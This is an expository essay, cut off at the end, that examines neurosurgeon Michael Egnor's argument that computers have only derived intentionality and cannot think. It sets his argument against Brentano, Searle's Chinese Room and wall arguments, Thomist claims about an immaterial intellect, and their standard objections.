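# Michael Egnor's argument that computers have only derived intentionality and cannot think

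## Who Michael Egnor is, and what intentionality means

Michael Egnor is an American neurosurgeon who argues on philosophical grounds that computers cannot think and never will. He holds that every thought is about something by its own nature, whereas a computation is about only what people take it to be about. He takes the first claim from Franz Brentano, a 19th-century German philosopher, and much of the second from the American philosopher John Searle. He places both within a view of the soul that goes back to Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas. If the argument works, it applies to every computer, so better performance would not refute it.

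### Egnor's career and where he makes the case

Egnor is a professor of neurosurgery and pediatrics at Stony Brook University, part of the State University of New York, where he directs the neurosurgery residency. He has an international reputation for research on hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain, according to Stony Brook University's *Michael Egnor, MD*. He joined the faculty in 1991, according to Hachette Book Group's *Michael Egnor*. In Intelligent Design the Future's podcast *Neurosurgeon and Engineer Critique a Materialist Theory of Consciousness* (2026), he said he had done 7,000 brain operations.

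He also writes for Mind Matters News, a website and podcast that the Discovery Institute runs through its Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence. The Discovery Institute, in Seattle, promotes intelligent design, the claim that living things show the work of a designer. Biologists overwhelmingly reject intelligent design as science. Egnor defends it, along with the existence of the soul. In the Mind Matters podcast *The Unique Properties of the Human Mind*, he said that as a student he was an enthusiastic materialist who expected the anatomy of the brain to explain what people are. He converted to Christianity about 25 years ago, partly, he said, because of what he had seen of minds and brains in his work.

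Egnor was writing about intentionality before the present wave of AI. In December 2008 he posted a reply to the neurologist Steven Novella, who had criticised the idea that intentionality sets the mind apart from matter. A few weeks later Novella (2009) called Egnor's position "dualism of the gaps", meaning that Egnor filled gaps in current neuroscience with an immaterial mind. Egnor answered that Novella filled the same gaps with materialism. Novella's charge has some force against Egnor's claims from brain surgery, which rest on what neuroscientists have so far failed to find. It has less force against his argument about meaning, because he thinks that even a complete physical description would leave meaning out.

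Ten years later he applied the argument to AI. *Neurosurgeon Outlines Why Machines Can’t Think* expanded on remarks he had made on July 11, 2018, at the launch of the Walter Bradley Center. That September Egnor (2018) compared computers to baseball gloves, which adapt to the hand with use but learn nothing, and wrote that "machine learning" is only a metaphor. In September 2020, in Mind Matters' *Can Computers Think?* (2020), he asked the computer scientist and philosopher Bernardo Kastrup whether computers can think. He then wrote two short articles, Mind Matters' *Why Consciousness Shows That Materialism Is False* (2020) that December and Mind Matters' *Why “the Mind Is Just a Computation” Is a Fatally Flawed Idea* (2021) the following March. The second is his most concise statement of the argument that computers cannot think. Mind Matters' *Franz Brentano* also lists his public exchanges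 with the philosopher David Papineau and the neuropsychologist Mark Solms.

Egnor's writing in books is more about the soul than about machines. He contributed a chapter, "Neuroscience and Dualism", to *Minding the Brain*, a collection that Menuge, Krouse and Marks (2023) edited for the Discovery Institute's own press. He also published *The Immortal Mind* (2025) with the writer Denyse O'Leary. According to Mind Matters' *Dr. Michael Egnor Reads From His New Book The Immortal Mind*, that book grew out of his puzzlement that surgeons could remove large parts of a brain and leave the patient able to reason. He has also continued to make podcasts, and one of the latest episodes is from August 2026. An earlier one, from Mind Matters (2024), deals with Thomistic dualism, the view after Aquinas that the soul is the form of the living body.

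All of these are popular works, and Egnor does not appear to have published the argument about computers in a philosophy journal. The closest is a technical paper, written with the engineer Robert Marks, against integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a mathematical measure of how the parts of a system share information. According to Marks on Intelligent Design the Future, the journal *Entropy* invited Egnor to submit, a reviewer wanted the two men to concede shortcomings, and the editor never sent a decision. They then took the paper to *BIO-Complexity*, where Marks is editor in chief. Marks said the managing editor handled the review without him. Egnor makes the argument from intentionality in articles of a page or two, which compress its premises and answer few objections. Its terms have a long professional literature, which Egnor relies on more than he explains.

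### Intentionality

Intentionality is the property of being about something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines it as the power of minds and mental states to represent or stand for things, properties and states of affairs. When a woman wonders whether it will rain, her mental state is about the weather. When she misses her dog, it is about the dog. The rain itself is not about anything. Egnor uses similarly everyday examples, writing in Mind Matters that he can think about lunch but that lunch is about nothing.

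Intentionality has no special connection with doing things on purpose, though the word misleads English readers into thinking so. Intending to buy bread has intentionality, but so does believing that the bakery is shut or hoping that it is open. A man who remembers the street he grew up in may intend nothing, yet his memory is about that street. The term comes from the Latin *tendere*, and the idea behind it is of a mind aimed at its object. Medieval logicians used the noun *intentio* for a concept, something present to the mind and true of things outside it. When Brentano revived the idea, he credited the scholastics, the philosophers of the medieval schools. Egnor's philosophy of mind comes from Aquinas, the best known of them.

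Aboutness differs from ordinary relations, and may not be a relation at all. If Cleopatra kisses Caesar, both of them must exist, but a reader can love Anna Karenina, who never existed. In a 1911 appendix to his main book, Brentano proposed that thinking of something is only "quasi-relational," because the thinker has to exist but the object need not.

A second oddity, made famous by the logician Gottlob Frege, is that whether someone believes something about an object can depend on how the object is described. A woman may believe that Hesperus is shining but not that Phosphorus is, because she does not know that both are names for Venus. By contrast, anyone who kicks the French prime minister kicks the same person however that person is described. A belief is also in some sense inside the believer, while what it is about may be centuries or light-years away. Anyone who hopes to find aboutness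 in a brain or a computer has to explain how a physical state could have all these features.

### Brentano's thesis

Brentano set out the idea in 1874, in *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint*. Philosophers usually take from it the claims that all mental phenomena are about something and that no physical phenomenon is. On the second claim, Brentano wrote, "No physical phenomenon exhibits anything like it." Together, the claims make intentionality the mark of the mental, a feature that all mental states have and nothing else does.

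In the 2018 article, Egnor says that Brentano "decisively" answered the question of what distinguishes thoughts from material things. Two years later, in Mind Matters, he reports a consensus among philosophers of mind that Brentano's definition is clear and simple. That overstates the agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same passage as full of complex, abstract and controversial ideas, though it also grants that the passage set the agenda for everything written on the subject since. Scholars still dispute what Brentano meant by the "intentional inexistence" of an object, which he said every mental phenomenon contains. He may have meant that the object exists in the mind, or that it need not exist, or both.

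In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Intentionality* (1998), the philosopher Tim Crane points out that Brentano used "phenomenon" in a partly idealist sense, closer to an appearance than to an object in the world. Analytic philosophers set that usage aside and read Brentano's thesis as a claim about mental and physical things. Egnor does the same when he says that a mountain or a pen lacks aboutness. This reading is respectable, but Egnor then has to defend the claim about mountains separately and cannot rely on Brentano's authority for it.

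The usual doubt about the first claim concerns pains and moods. A person can feel anxious about nothing in particular, or wake up elated for no reason. A toothache does not seem to be about anything either. Crane thinks that some of these cases are weaker counterexamples than they look. He suggests that undirected anxiety is at least directed at oneself, and that two pains that feel exactly alike, one in each hand, still differ in what they are directed on, because they seem to be in different places. But he allows that the nagging quality of a toothache seems to have no direction at all, and that this quality is essential to the pain. So aboutness is the whole nature of only some mental states.

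In 2021 Egnor wrote that all mental states have meaning, a strong and doubtful claim. But an argument about whether computers *think* requires only that all thoughts have meaning, and hardly anyone denies that a thought is about something. Egnor does need Brentano's second claim, that only mental states are about things. That claim faces an obvious difficulty, because road signs, maps and books have no minds but seem to be about things.

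### Intrinsic and derived intentionality

Philosophers answer this difficulty with a distinction that a shopping list can illustrate. A man notices that the milk has run out and thinks that he must buy some. His thought is about milk, and when he writes "milk" on a scrap of paper, the ink is about milk too. But the ink gets its meaning from people. English speakers use marks of that shape for that liquid, the man wrote them with that use in mind, and a stranger who finds the paper can read it because they share the convention. If nobody could read or write the language, the ink would be no more about milk than a coffee stain is. The man's thought, however, is about milk without anyone having to interpret it.

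The thought has *intrinsic* intentionality, which many writers call *original* intentionality. It is about something in itself, whether or not anyone interprets it. The list has *derived* intentionality. It is about something only because minds give it meaning. The introductory account by 1000-Word Philosophy (2014) attributes the distinction to Searle; Crane refers his readers to the philosopher John Haugeland for it. Given this distinction, a defender of Brentano can admit that books and road signs are about things and restate the second claim: only minds have intrinsic intentionality.

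Egnor seldom uses the technical labels but relies on the contrast constantly. In a conversation with Kastrup on Mind Matters, he said that any aboutness computers have comes from the people who program and use them. On this view, the words on a screen get their meaning from people, as the words on the shopping list do.

Crane observes that if anyone could establish that computers had original intentionality, it would be natural to say that a computer had a mind. This makes the distinction useful to Egnor, since it replaces the vague question of whether machines think with a more precise one about where their meaning comes from. But he cannot simply assume the answer, because saying that a computer's states have only derived intentionality is nearly the same as saying that it has no mind. Crane also mentions philosophers who hope to trace original intentionality to non-mental causal patterns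 in nature, like the one by which smoke means fire. If they are right, the restated second claim is false.

### Computation, the computational theory of mind and strong AI

Computation here means the step-by-step transformation of symbols or physical states by rules that refer only to their form. *Understanding Understanding* (2021) describes an algorithm as a set of rules for manipulating symbols based on their shapes. For example, a program that sorts the shopping list alphabetically compares codes for letters. It would sort a list of saints or poisons the same way, because its rules don't depend on what the words mean. Egnor similarly defines computation as matching an input to an output according to an algorithm.

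Computation also needs hardware, but not any particular kind. Kastrup, who worked for years as a computer engineer, told Egnor that he could do everything he does with billions of transistors using water pipes and pressure valves instead, though the device might be the size of the Earth. Philosophers call the form of symbols and the rules for handling them *syntax*, and what the symbols mean *semantics*.

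The computational theory of mind holds that thinking is a computation the brain carries out. Egnor, who also calls it computer functionalism, names the philosophers Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor among its defenders. He sums it up in the slogan that the mind is to the brain as software is to hardware. The theory allows that thoughts have meaning. Fodor took aboutness seriously enough to want it explained in other terms, and wrote that if it is real, "it must really be something else".

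Strong AI is Searle's name for the claim that a suitably programmed computer would have a mind and not merely simulate one. He summarized it as the view that "all there is to having a mind is having a program". He contrasted it with weak AI, the view that a computer can simulate mental processes, just as it can simulate a storm without producing rain. He used a third term, cognitivism, for the view that the brain is a digital computer.

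The computational theory is about human beings, but it leads easily to strong AI, which is about programs. If thinking consists in running a program, and programs do not depend on what runs them, then a computer with the right program thinks. Egnor rejects both the computational theory and strong AI. But strong AI is a claim about what a program alone can do, so a person can reject it and still believe that some artificial machine, built in the right way, could have a mind.

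## Egnor's argument that thoughts have meaning and computations do not

Egnor usually makes the argument in a few sentences with an everyday example. Put together from his articles and interviews, and in the strongest wording they allow, it runs:

1. Every thought is intrinsically about something.
2. A computation turns inputs into outputs by rules that refer only to the form of symbols or physical states. What the symbols mean plays no part.
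3. Whatever meaning a computation carries comes from the people who program and use the computer.
4. So no computation is intrinsically about anything.
5. So no thought is a computation.

The last step is valid, because if all thoughts have a property that no computation has, no thought is a computation. The claim that no computation is intrinsically about anything is harder to establish. It doesn't follow from the fact that computers work by form alone, since a postal worker can sort letters by postcode without reading them, and the letters still have meaning. Egnor's argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that people supply all the meaning a computer's states have.

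Egnor's wording varies. In 2021 he wrote in Mind Matters that computation is "never intrinsically about anything". The computer scientist Jeffrey Shallit, who believes that computers think, had objected to a similar statement. Egnor (2020) replied in *Jeffrey Shallit, a computer scientist, doesn’t know how computers work* that patterns in computers have meaning only when people cause them by programming and using the machines. In a 2025 Mind Matters podcast he dropped the qualification and said that computation never has meaning. The qualified claim is the one worth testing, since an essay on a screen plainly means something to its readers. Philosophers would say that the essay has derived intentionality. Egnor does not use that phrase in the 2018 or 2021 article, and the philosopher Angus Menuge summed up Egnor's view as "no intrinsic intentionality" on the 2025 podcast.

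### The word processor and the camera

In the 2018 article, Egnor imagines typing "broccoli tastes good" on a computer and then "broccoli tastes bad". The sentences have opposite meanings, but the hardware and the program are the same both times. He concludes that the computation is identical and therefore does not depend on meaning.

The computation is not identical by Egnor's own definition, which includes the input and the output. Only the algorithm stays the same, while the keystrokes and the numbers the computer stores are different. In the standard code for English text, "good" is 103, 111, 111, 100 and "bad" is 98, 97, 100. A defender of the computational theory also wouldn't expect the program to change, because on that theory a particular thought is a state or process that arises as the program runs. One program could therefore have contradictory thoughts at different times, as one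 brain can.

Egnor could answer that numbers are only more form, and a different example would support that answer better. Suppose an English speaker and a German speaker each title a document "Gift", which means poison in German. The input, the program and the stored numbers can be the same in both cases while the meaning differs, so nothing inside the computer determines what the word is about. The broccoli sentences don't show this. Something outside the computer could still determine it without anyone's interpretation, such as a causal connection to presents or poisons.

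Egnor draws a second argument from the word processor. If computation had a meaning of its own, he said on the 2025 podcast, nobody could use it for other purposes, and people would have to buy a different program for every opinion. He made the same argument with the sentences "I believe global warming is true" and "I believe global warming is false" in a conversation with the podcaster Pat Flynn, which Mind Matters' *Exploring the Immaterial Mind* carries in full. But a secretary with firm views on global warming can type an essay for either side, so having thoughts of one's own does not prevent one from expressing other people's. Egnor's example does show that typing requires no understanding, which is why a word processor can handle it, but it does not show whether any other computation involves understanding.

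The camera example, also from 2018, is meant to make the same point, since one camera can photograph a sunny day and a starry night. But it fits badly with Egnor's claim that human minds put in all the meaning. A person chose the words in the broccoli sentences, but if a fox sets off an automatic camera at night, nobody chose the fox. The picture is of that particular fox because light from it reached the lens. Egnor's best answer is that causing something is different from being what it is about. The fox also causes its footprints, but the mud is not *about* foxes until a tracker reads it. Still, people's intentions cannot be what links the picture to that particular fox, though they may explain why it is a picture at all.

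### A program whose next step depends on the sentence

The word processor suits Egnor's argument because engineers designed it to ignore what sentences mean. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, works differently. It turns the text so far into lists of numbers and adjusts the numbers for each word based on the other words. It then uses the result to calculate how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is. It adds one of them to the text and starts again.

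A language model will tend to continue "Broccoli tastes good, so at dinner I" differently from "Broccoli tastes bad, so at dinner I", perhaps by describing a second helping in the first case and a full plate left behind in the second. A capable model will also continue "Broccoli is delicious" much as it continues "Broccoli tastes good", despite the different wording, but it will treat "Broccoli tastes good to nobody" quite differently, even though that sentence contains the original word for word. So its output depends on what sentences mean in a way that a word processor's does not. If "indifferent to meaning" means that differences in meaning don't affect what the computer does next, language models are a counterexample.

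Egnor can reasonably reply that sensitivity to patterns of words is still sensitivity to form. A model treats "delicious" like "good" because the two words appeared in similar contexts in its training text. Its steps are operations such as multiplication and addition, and none of them refers to a vegetable. If another civilisation had produced exactly the same text while talking about different things, the same training on that text would yield an identical model. On this view, the patterns track meaning only because the people who wrote the text meant something by it.

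This saves the premise that computation follows form, but it weakens another part of the argument. The premise is now only that the rules don't refer to meaning, and the same seems true of the brain. Whether a neuron fires depends on chemistry and electrical charge, regardless of what the signal may be about. If following form were enough to exclude intrinsic meaning, nothing the brain does would have intrinsic meaning either.

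Egnor accepts part of that conclusion, because he thinks abstract reasoning does not come from the brain, but he says memories and emotions do. He told Flynn that a seizure, a random electrical discharge, can bring back the memory of one's mother's face. That memory is about one's mother. He also says his dog appreciates the meaning of bacon more deeply than he does, though she never thinks abstractly and has no idea of nutrition. By his own account, some bodily processes produce states with meaning, so he needs a further reason to deny that computers can have such states. The reason he gave Flynn is that only a living thing with a soul can be conscious, a claim the broccoli sentences do not support.

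### The map and its city

In his 2021 article, Egnor argues that thoughts cannot be symbols. A symbol, he says, presupposes what it represents. A map of a city, for example, depends on there being a city and is distinct from it. What appears on his screen likewise depends on the thought he wants to express, so it cannot be that thought. He concludes that thinking cannot be the manipulation of symbols.

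The map comparison shows that a representation is different from what it represents. A symbol for a thought is therefore not that thought, but the computational theory does not say it is. The theory says that a thought about Paris involves a symbol in the brain for Paris. The comparison fits this theory better than it fits Egnor's conclusion, because a thought about a city, like a map, represents the city without being it.

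Egnor reaches his conclusion by changing what the symbol stands for. The map stands for a city, while the words on his screen express a thought he already has. If every symbol had to express an earlier thought, thoughts could not be symbols. But Fodor and others who hold the computational theory believe that symbols in the brain have meaning without anyone using them to express anything. Egnor assumes they are wrong, and the map gives no reason to think so. It is also doubtful that a symbol always presupposes what it represents, because planners draw maps of towns before anybody builds them, and some of those towns are never built.

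A better version of the argument would start from the need for interpretation. A map guides only someone who can read it. If thoughts were symbols like those on a map, something in the mind would have to read them, and its understanding would be another thought that needed a reader, and so on without end. Some state must therefore have meaning without being read. This is a sound reason to believe in intrinsic intentionality, but it doesn't show whether that state is immaterial. Fodor could agree that the brain doesn't read its symbols and say that it uses them as a thermostat uses the bend of a metal strip. Egnor would then ask what makes such a state *about* anything, which is a fair question that the comparison with a map doesn't settle.

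### The Tinkertoy computer

Egnor takes another comparison from Edward Feser, a philosopher in the tradition of Aquinas, whom he quotes at length in *Computers Are No Smarter Than Tinkertoys* (Mind Matters, 2019). Feser argues that computers exploit a parallel between logical relations and causal ones. Engineers arrange wires so that one voltage causes another in a pattern that matches a rule of logic. One could do the same with Tinkertoys, a children's construction set of rods and wheels. Apart from its designers' intentions, Feser writes, a Tinkertoy computer is only sticks moving around "as stupidly as if they had been tossed down the stairs". Egnor adds that all the logic "in" a computer is human logic.

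A logic gate, one of the small circuits from which engineers build computers, shows what is right about this. Take a gate whose output voltage is high only when both of its inputs are high. If high stands for "true", the gate computes AND, because the output is true only when both inputs are. But an engineer can equally let *low* stand for "true". The output is low whenever at least one input is low, so the same gate, with its behavior unchanged, now computes OR. The voltages are compatible with both readings. This is a stronger argument than the appeal to sticks because it doesn't depend on how unpromising the materials look, and individual neurons look as unpromising as sticks.

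The comparison with sticks falling downstairs goes too far, however. Someone could build a Tinkertoy machine that answers every move in noughts and crosses with a good one, and it would keep doing so even if everyone forgot what it was for. Tossed sticks would not, because they are not physically arranged to work together in this way. Egnor can accept this and still deny that organisation amounts to meaning, since a heart is highly organised too and its beats are not about anything. But he then needs to show that *no* organisation could amount to meaning, including one that connects the parts to the outside world through sensors and limbs. The example of the ambiguous gate does not show this, because a gate on a bench has no such connections.

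Feser also compares AI to stage magic, and Egnor uses the comparison. He says that however good the trick, nobody should believe that the magicians Penn and Teller really sawed a woman in half. But finding the trapdoor shows that the trick was not magic because real magic would not need one. For a mechanism inside a computer to show in the same way that the computer does not think, real thinking must have no mechanism. Egnor believes this about abstract thought, but the people he is arguing with do not.

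### What Egnor says about chatbots

Since language models became popular, Egnor has mostly repeated the argument without adapting it to them. In the conversation with Flynn, recorded about a year before *The Immortal Mind* appeared in June 2025, he said that an AI knows nothing, just as a watch does not know what time it is. He said that everything an AI produces is what people put in, although "we don't always understand what we put in". He also called AI an idol that people will end up worshipping. Flynn brought up ChatGPT, remarking that anyone who works with it on complex concepts soon sees that it does not think. Egnor agreed and said that it was "plastered together".

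In 2025, Mind Matters' *Artificial Intelligence Is Nothing Like a Brain — or a Mind* quoted Egnor as saying that people who interact with AI are really interacting with its designers and programmers. He called AI "human intelligence, disguised and leveraged by computation" and compared it to the Wizard of Oz, a man hidden behind a curtain. None of these remarks is about how a language model works.

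His colleagues have said more about that. On the 2025 podcast, Brian Krouse, a software engineer and an editor of *Minding the Brain*, compared language models to sophisticated text completion and said they make false statements because they fill gaps with what is likely, whether or not it is true. Denyse O'Leary, Egnor's co-author, wrote in Mind Matters' *When the Computer Tried Being a Mind, It Almost…* (2024) that nothing in a computer's mechanical steps would generate mental states. She quotes Egnor only for his joke that computer functionalism's one merit is that it concisely describes what the mind is not. Richard Stevens, a lawyer, makes a different case in Mind Matters' *Brain Surgeon Shows Why AI Can Never Become Human* (2025). Drawing on the brain surgery in *The Immortal Mind*, he argues that a computer fails when someone removes parts of it, whereas people can lose much of the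 brain and keep their minds. This argument concerns what minds depend on and would not show where a computer's meaning comes from.

Egnor's claim that users are dealing with programmers is hard to accept as it stands. Programmers choose a language model's structure and how to train it, but they do not write its replies and often cannot predict them. If the meaning comes from people, more of it comes from the many who wrote the training text than from the programmers. No person is involved while the model produces an answer, either. Egnor could accept both corrections and still hold that the meaning is derived from people, since a book also carries its author's meaning when the author is absent.

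New sentences are a harder case for Egnor's argument. He wrote in 2019 that all the thought in a computer program is really human thought, but a chatbot can produce a sentence that nobody has ever thought. Egnor admits that the chess program on his phone beats him even at its easiest levels, and no programmer chose its moves in those games one by one. He could reply that a new sentence gets its meaning from English speakers' conventions, whoever or whatever produces it. Yet a podcast conversation between Egnor and Robert Marks begins with the example of spilled ink that happens to form the words "It's going to snow", and the claim that nobody would believe those words had real meaning. Unlike the spilled ink, a chatbot's forecast of snow depends on the question and on what people have written about weather. But no person had the thought and then wrote it down, as someone does with a shopping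 list.

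## From Searle's Chinese Room to the claim that machines can never think

Searle's best-known argument concerns programs that, like chatbots, give sensible answers nobody wrote in advance. In the 1970s, the computer scientist Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one such story, a man's hamburger arrives burned to a crisp and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. A program of this kind could answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't say so. Some researchers held that such programs literally understood the stories. Searle (1980) replied in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* with a thought experiment that he applied to every possible program.

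### The Chinese Room

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. When people outside pass in more Chinese characters, he uses the rules to identify them by shape alone and work out which characters to hand back. He doesn't know that the people outside call what they pass in "questions" and what he hands back "answers". The rules are so good that his answers look exactly like those of a native speaker. He also answers questions about stories in English equally well, but he understands the English and not a word of the Chinese. In following the rules, he has done everything a computer does when it runs the program, so he concludes that running the program would not make a computer understand Chinese either.

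Ten years later, Searle, in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, reduced the argument to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Programs are purely formal. They have syntax.
2. Human minds have contents. They have semantics.
3. Syntax by itself is neither the same as semantics nor enough to produce it.
4. So programs by themselves are neither the same as minds nor enough to produce them.

The first two premises are close to Egnor's. Searle had written in 1980 that any intentionality computers appear to have is only in the minds of their programmers and users. But the room supports the third premise better than Egnor's word processor does. A word processor treats all sentences alike, while the program in the room answers each question correctly and the man running it still understands nothing.

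Searle also extended the argument to neural networks, which include language models. He imagined a "Chinese gym" full of English speakers, each doing the work of one unit in the network, and pointed out that one man could do any computation that many do at once. A person could in principle do a language model's arithmetic by hand without learning what any of the words meant.

### The systems and robot replies

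Critics who give the *systems reply* agree that the man understands no Chinese. They compare him to a computer's processor and say that the whole system, including the rules and his notes, understands it. Searle answers that the man could memorize the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the whole system, but he still wouldn't know which Chinese word means "hamburger". Searle concludes that nothing in the system understands Chinese.

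That last step is doubtful, because something in a person can do what the person cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reports an example from the philosopher Jack Copeland: parts of the mind may solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, though few cricketers could solve them. Another philosopher, David Cole, imagines someone outside the room passing in questions such as "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The replies would not describe Searle. If the program creates any understanding, it belongs to someone with different memories and opinions, so Searle's ignorance of Chinese is no evidence that this understanding is absent.

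Searle thinks that only someone in the grip of an ideology would believe in this second mind. He says his critics infer it from the good answers, when the dispute is about whether good answers are enough. This is a fair complaint, but Searle relies on intuition as well. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland compare him to a man who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light and wrongly concludes that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. The man sees nothing because his waves oscillate far too slowly to be visible. Someone who shuffles symbols by hand may be just as badly placed to notice understanding in the system as a whole. The comparison shows that the Chinese Room doesn't prove the system lacks understanding, though it doesn't show that the system understands.

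Others give the *robot reply*, which suggests putting the computer in a robot with a camera, arms and legs so that it can connect the word "hamburger" with hamburgers. Searle notes that this concedes part of his case, that thinking is more than handling symbols. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some symbols he receives come from the camera and some he sends out move the legs, but he doesn't know this, and to him they are only more squiggles. Fodor replied that a man shuffling symbols may be the wrong kind of link between a robot and the world, but that this doesn't make every link wrong. Searle's example leaves open whether the right causal connections would give the robot's symbols meaning, and several theories of meaning depend on such connections.

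### Searle's wall

Egnor makes little use of the Chinese Room. He mentions it in one sentence of his 2021 Mind Matters article, as Searle's most famous argument, and does not appear to have developed it elsewhere. The article relies instead on another argument, known as Searle's wall.

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, an address to the American Philosophical Association, Searle asked what makes something a computer. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who founded the theory of computation, had defined a computer in terms of operations on 0s and 1s. But the 0s and 1s in a physical computer are voltages that engineers treat as numerals. Searle argued that on this definition anything is a computer under some description. He said the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matched the program's structure.

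Suppose a program passes through the states A, B, A and C, and the molecules in the wall are in four different arrangements at four successive moments. If the first and third arrangements count as A, the second as B and the fourth as C, the wall has "run" the program. A big enough wall would run any program this way, including any that the brain runs. Egnor concludes that if thinking were computation, the wall behind him would think just as he does, which is nonsense.

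The usual reply is that running a program involves more than passing through the right states once. If someone types a different letter, a word processor must display a different letter. A program therefore determines what would happen for inputs that never arrive, and nothing in a wall does that. The philosophers David Chalmers, Ned Block and John Haugeland all make versions of this reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Egnor rests his case on the absurdity of a wall running a program, but Searle himself thought that a tighter definition of computation, one that required causal relations among the program's states, could probably block that result.

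He also took the passage from a 2013 paper by the philosopher James Blackmon, who quotes it to argue against it. Blackmon does not think the usual reply settles the matter, because someone who is free enough with descriptions can find a match for the unused inputs too. He objects instead that Searle's reasoning would mean even ordinary computers run no programs. He proposes that a system runs a program relative to a way of matching physical states to the program's states, much as a train really moves, but relative to the ground.

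Searle made a deeper objection that he thought no new definition could answer. He argued that being a 0 or a 1 is not a physical property like mass, so a physical state is a step in a computation only relative to someone who interprets it that way. This is hard to reconcile with Egnor's case against machines. If Searle is right, "it only follows syntax" is itself an interpretation that people place on a computer, and it does not settle what the physical machine can do.

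### Where Searle and Egnor part

Searle never concluded that machines cannot think. When he asked in 1980 whether a machine could think, he answered, "obviously, yes. We are precisely such machines." He wrote that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours would think too, because the same causes have the same effects. He thought different materials might also work, just as something other than chlorophyll might carry out photosynthesis. In 1990 he said that, for all we know, silicon chips could be among those materials, and he called it "up for grabs" whether only biological systems can think.

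Searle objected only to the idea that running the right program is enough for thinking, whatever runs it. In his view, a thinking machine would need causal powers at least equal to those of the brain, just as an electric engine must be as powerful as a gasoline engine to drive a car as fast. Searle did not say what these powers are, so we cannot use his argument to determine which machines have them.

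Searle derived this requirement from a fourth premise, that brains cause minds. Egnor can accept the first three premises but has to reject this one. He told Flynn on Mind Matters that the intellect and the will need a working brain but that the brain is not sufficient for them. He acknowledges that he and Searle differ, describing Searle as "an atheist and not a dualist". Mind Matters' *Does Neuroscience Show That We Are Mere Biological Machines?* (2025) reported that Egnor debated the historian of science Michael Shermer at the 2025 COSM conference on whether people are biological machines and presented his strongest evidence that they are not.

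Searle complained that people often treat dualism as the only alternative to the view that the brain is a computer. He held a third view, that the brain produces thought as the stomach digests food, not by running a program. Egnor needs a further premise, that the intellect is immaterial, to extend Searle's conclusion about programs to every possible machine.

### The arguments for an immaterial intellect

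Egnor takes this premise from Aquinas, whom he says he came to understand through Feser's books. For Aristotle and Aquinas, every living thing has a soul, the form that makes its body alive. A plant's soul gives it growth, nutrition and reproduction. An animal's soul adds movement and sensation, and a human soul adds intellect and will. On this view, only the intellect and the will work without a bodily organ. The supporting arguments therefore have to show that no organ could do what the intellect does, not merely that abstract thought differs from seeing or feeling.

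Egnor uses the chiliagon, a thousand-sided figure that Descartes made famous, to argue that understanding is different from picturing. In Mind Matters' *Neuroscience, Free Will, and the Soul*, he points out that nobody can picture a chiliagon accurately, because the mental image looks like a circle. But anyone can understand it and work out, for example, that half of it has 500 sides.

This is true, but it excludes the brain only if everything in the brain works like a picture. A computer can store the number of sides and calculate that each angle of a regular chiliagon is 179.64 degrees, against about 179.6396 for a figure with 999 sides. It can therefore distinguish two shapes that no mental image could. A Thomist (a follower of Aquinas) would say that the computer does not *understand* either shape. That may be right, but it needs a separate argument, because the difference between concepts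 and pictures does not show it.

Feser, whom Egnor follows on such questions, draws a more general contrast between concepts, which are abstract and universal, and physical symbols, which are always concrete and individual. The concept of a triangle covers every triangle, but any drawing of one has particular angles. However, a representation need not share the features of what it represents. The printed word "triangle" is one particular mark, yet it applies to all triangles. The Thomist will reply that a mind gives the word its generality, so the dispute is again about where meaning comes from.

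A similar argument could be made from infinity. A brain is finite, but people understand that the counting numbers never end, so it may seem that something other than the brain must grasp them. But a finite rule can describe an infinite series. "Start at one and keep adding one" covers all the counting numbers, and nobody has to hold them all in mind to see that there is no last one. Human understanding of infinity is also limited. When Robert Marks raised infinity with Egnor on the same podcast, he agreed with the physicist George Gamow that people cannot comprehend infinities beyond the third size.

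Feser also defends a more powerful argument, which the American philosopher James Ross published in 1992. Suppose a machine has always given the correct sums. Its behavior fits addition, but it also fits a rule that matches addition for all the numbers the machine will ever handle and gives 5 for anything larger. Ross held that no physical fact about the machine determines which rule it follows. But a person who adds is definitely adding, and nobody could reason validly if thoughts were not definite in this way. Ross concluded that such thinking cannot be a physical process. If the argument is sound, no purely physical machine can think in this way, including a robot with sensors or an artificial brain with all the powers Searle requires.

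The main objection is that the puzzle also applies to people. The example of the two rules comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke, who used it to ask what makes it true that a *person* means addition. Everything the person has ever said, pictured or felt also fits both rules. Ross's answer, that people cannot coherently doubt that they follow definite rules, may show that thoughts are definite, but it doesn't explain how being immaterial makes them so. If an immaterial intellect can have a definite meaning with no further explanation, a materialist can fairly ask why a brain cannot.

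Egnor also cites the work of Wilder Penfield, a Montreal neurosurgeon who operated on about 1,100 epilepsy patients while they were awake and electrically stimulated their brains to map them. According to Egnor, Penfield could produce movements, perceptions, emotions and memories but never abstract thought, and seizures likewise never make anyone do calculus. Penfield came to believe that the intellect and will do not come from the brain. The evidence falls well short of supporting that conclusion. Mathematical reasoning may require many areas of the brain to work together in a precise order, which a crude local current would be unlikely to produce. Similarly, a random spark in a computer might light up part of the screen but would not make the computer solve an equation, and nobody infers from this that computers solve equations by immaterial means.

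### Animals, hearts and artifacts

Egnor took from Brentano the premise that no material object is inherently about anything, which is hard to reconcile with Aquinas's view that animals perceive through bodily organs. When Egnor's dog sees her food bowl, her seeing is about the bowl. On the Thomist view, that seeing is an act of her eyes and brain, and her soul is the form of her body, with no power that works apart from it. Egnor can still say that only minds have intentionality, since he grants dogs minds of a kind, but he cannot also say that nothing material has it.

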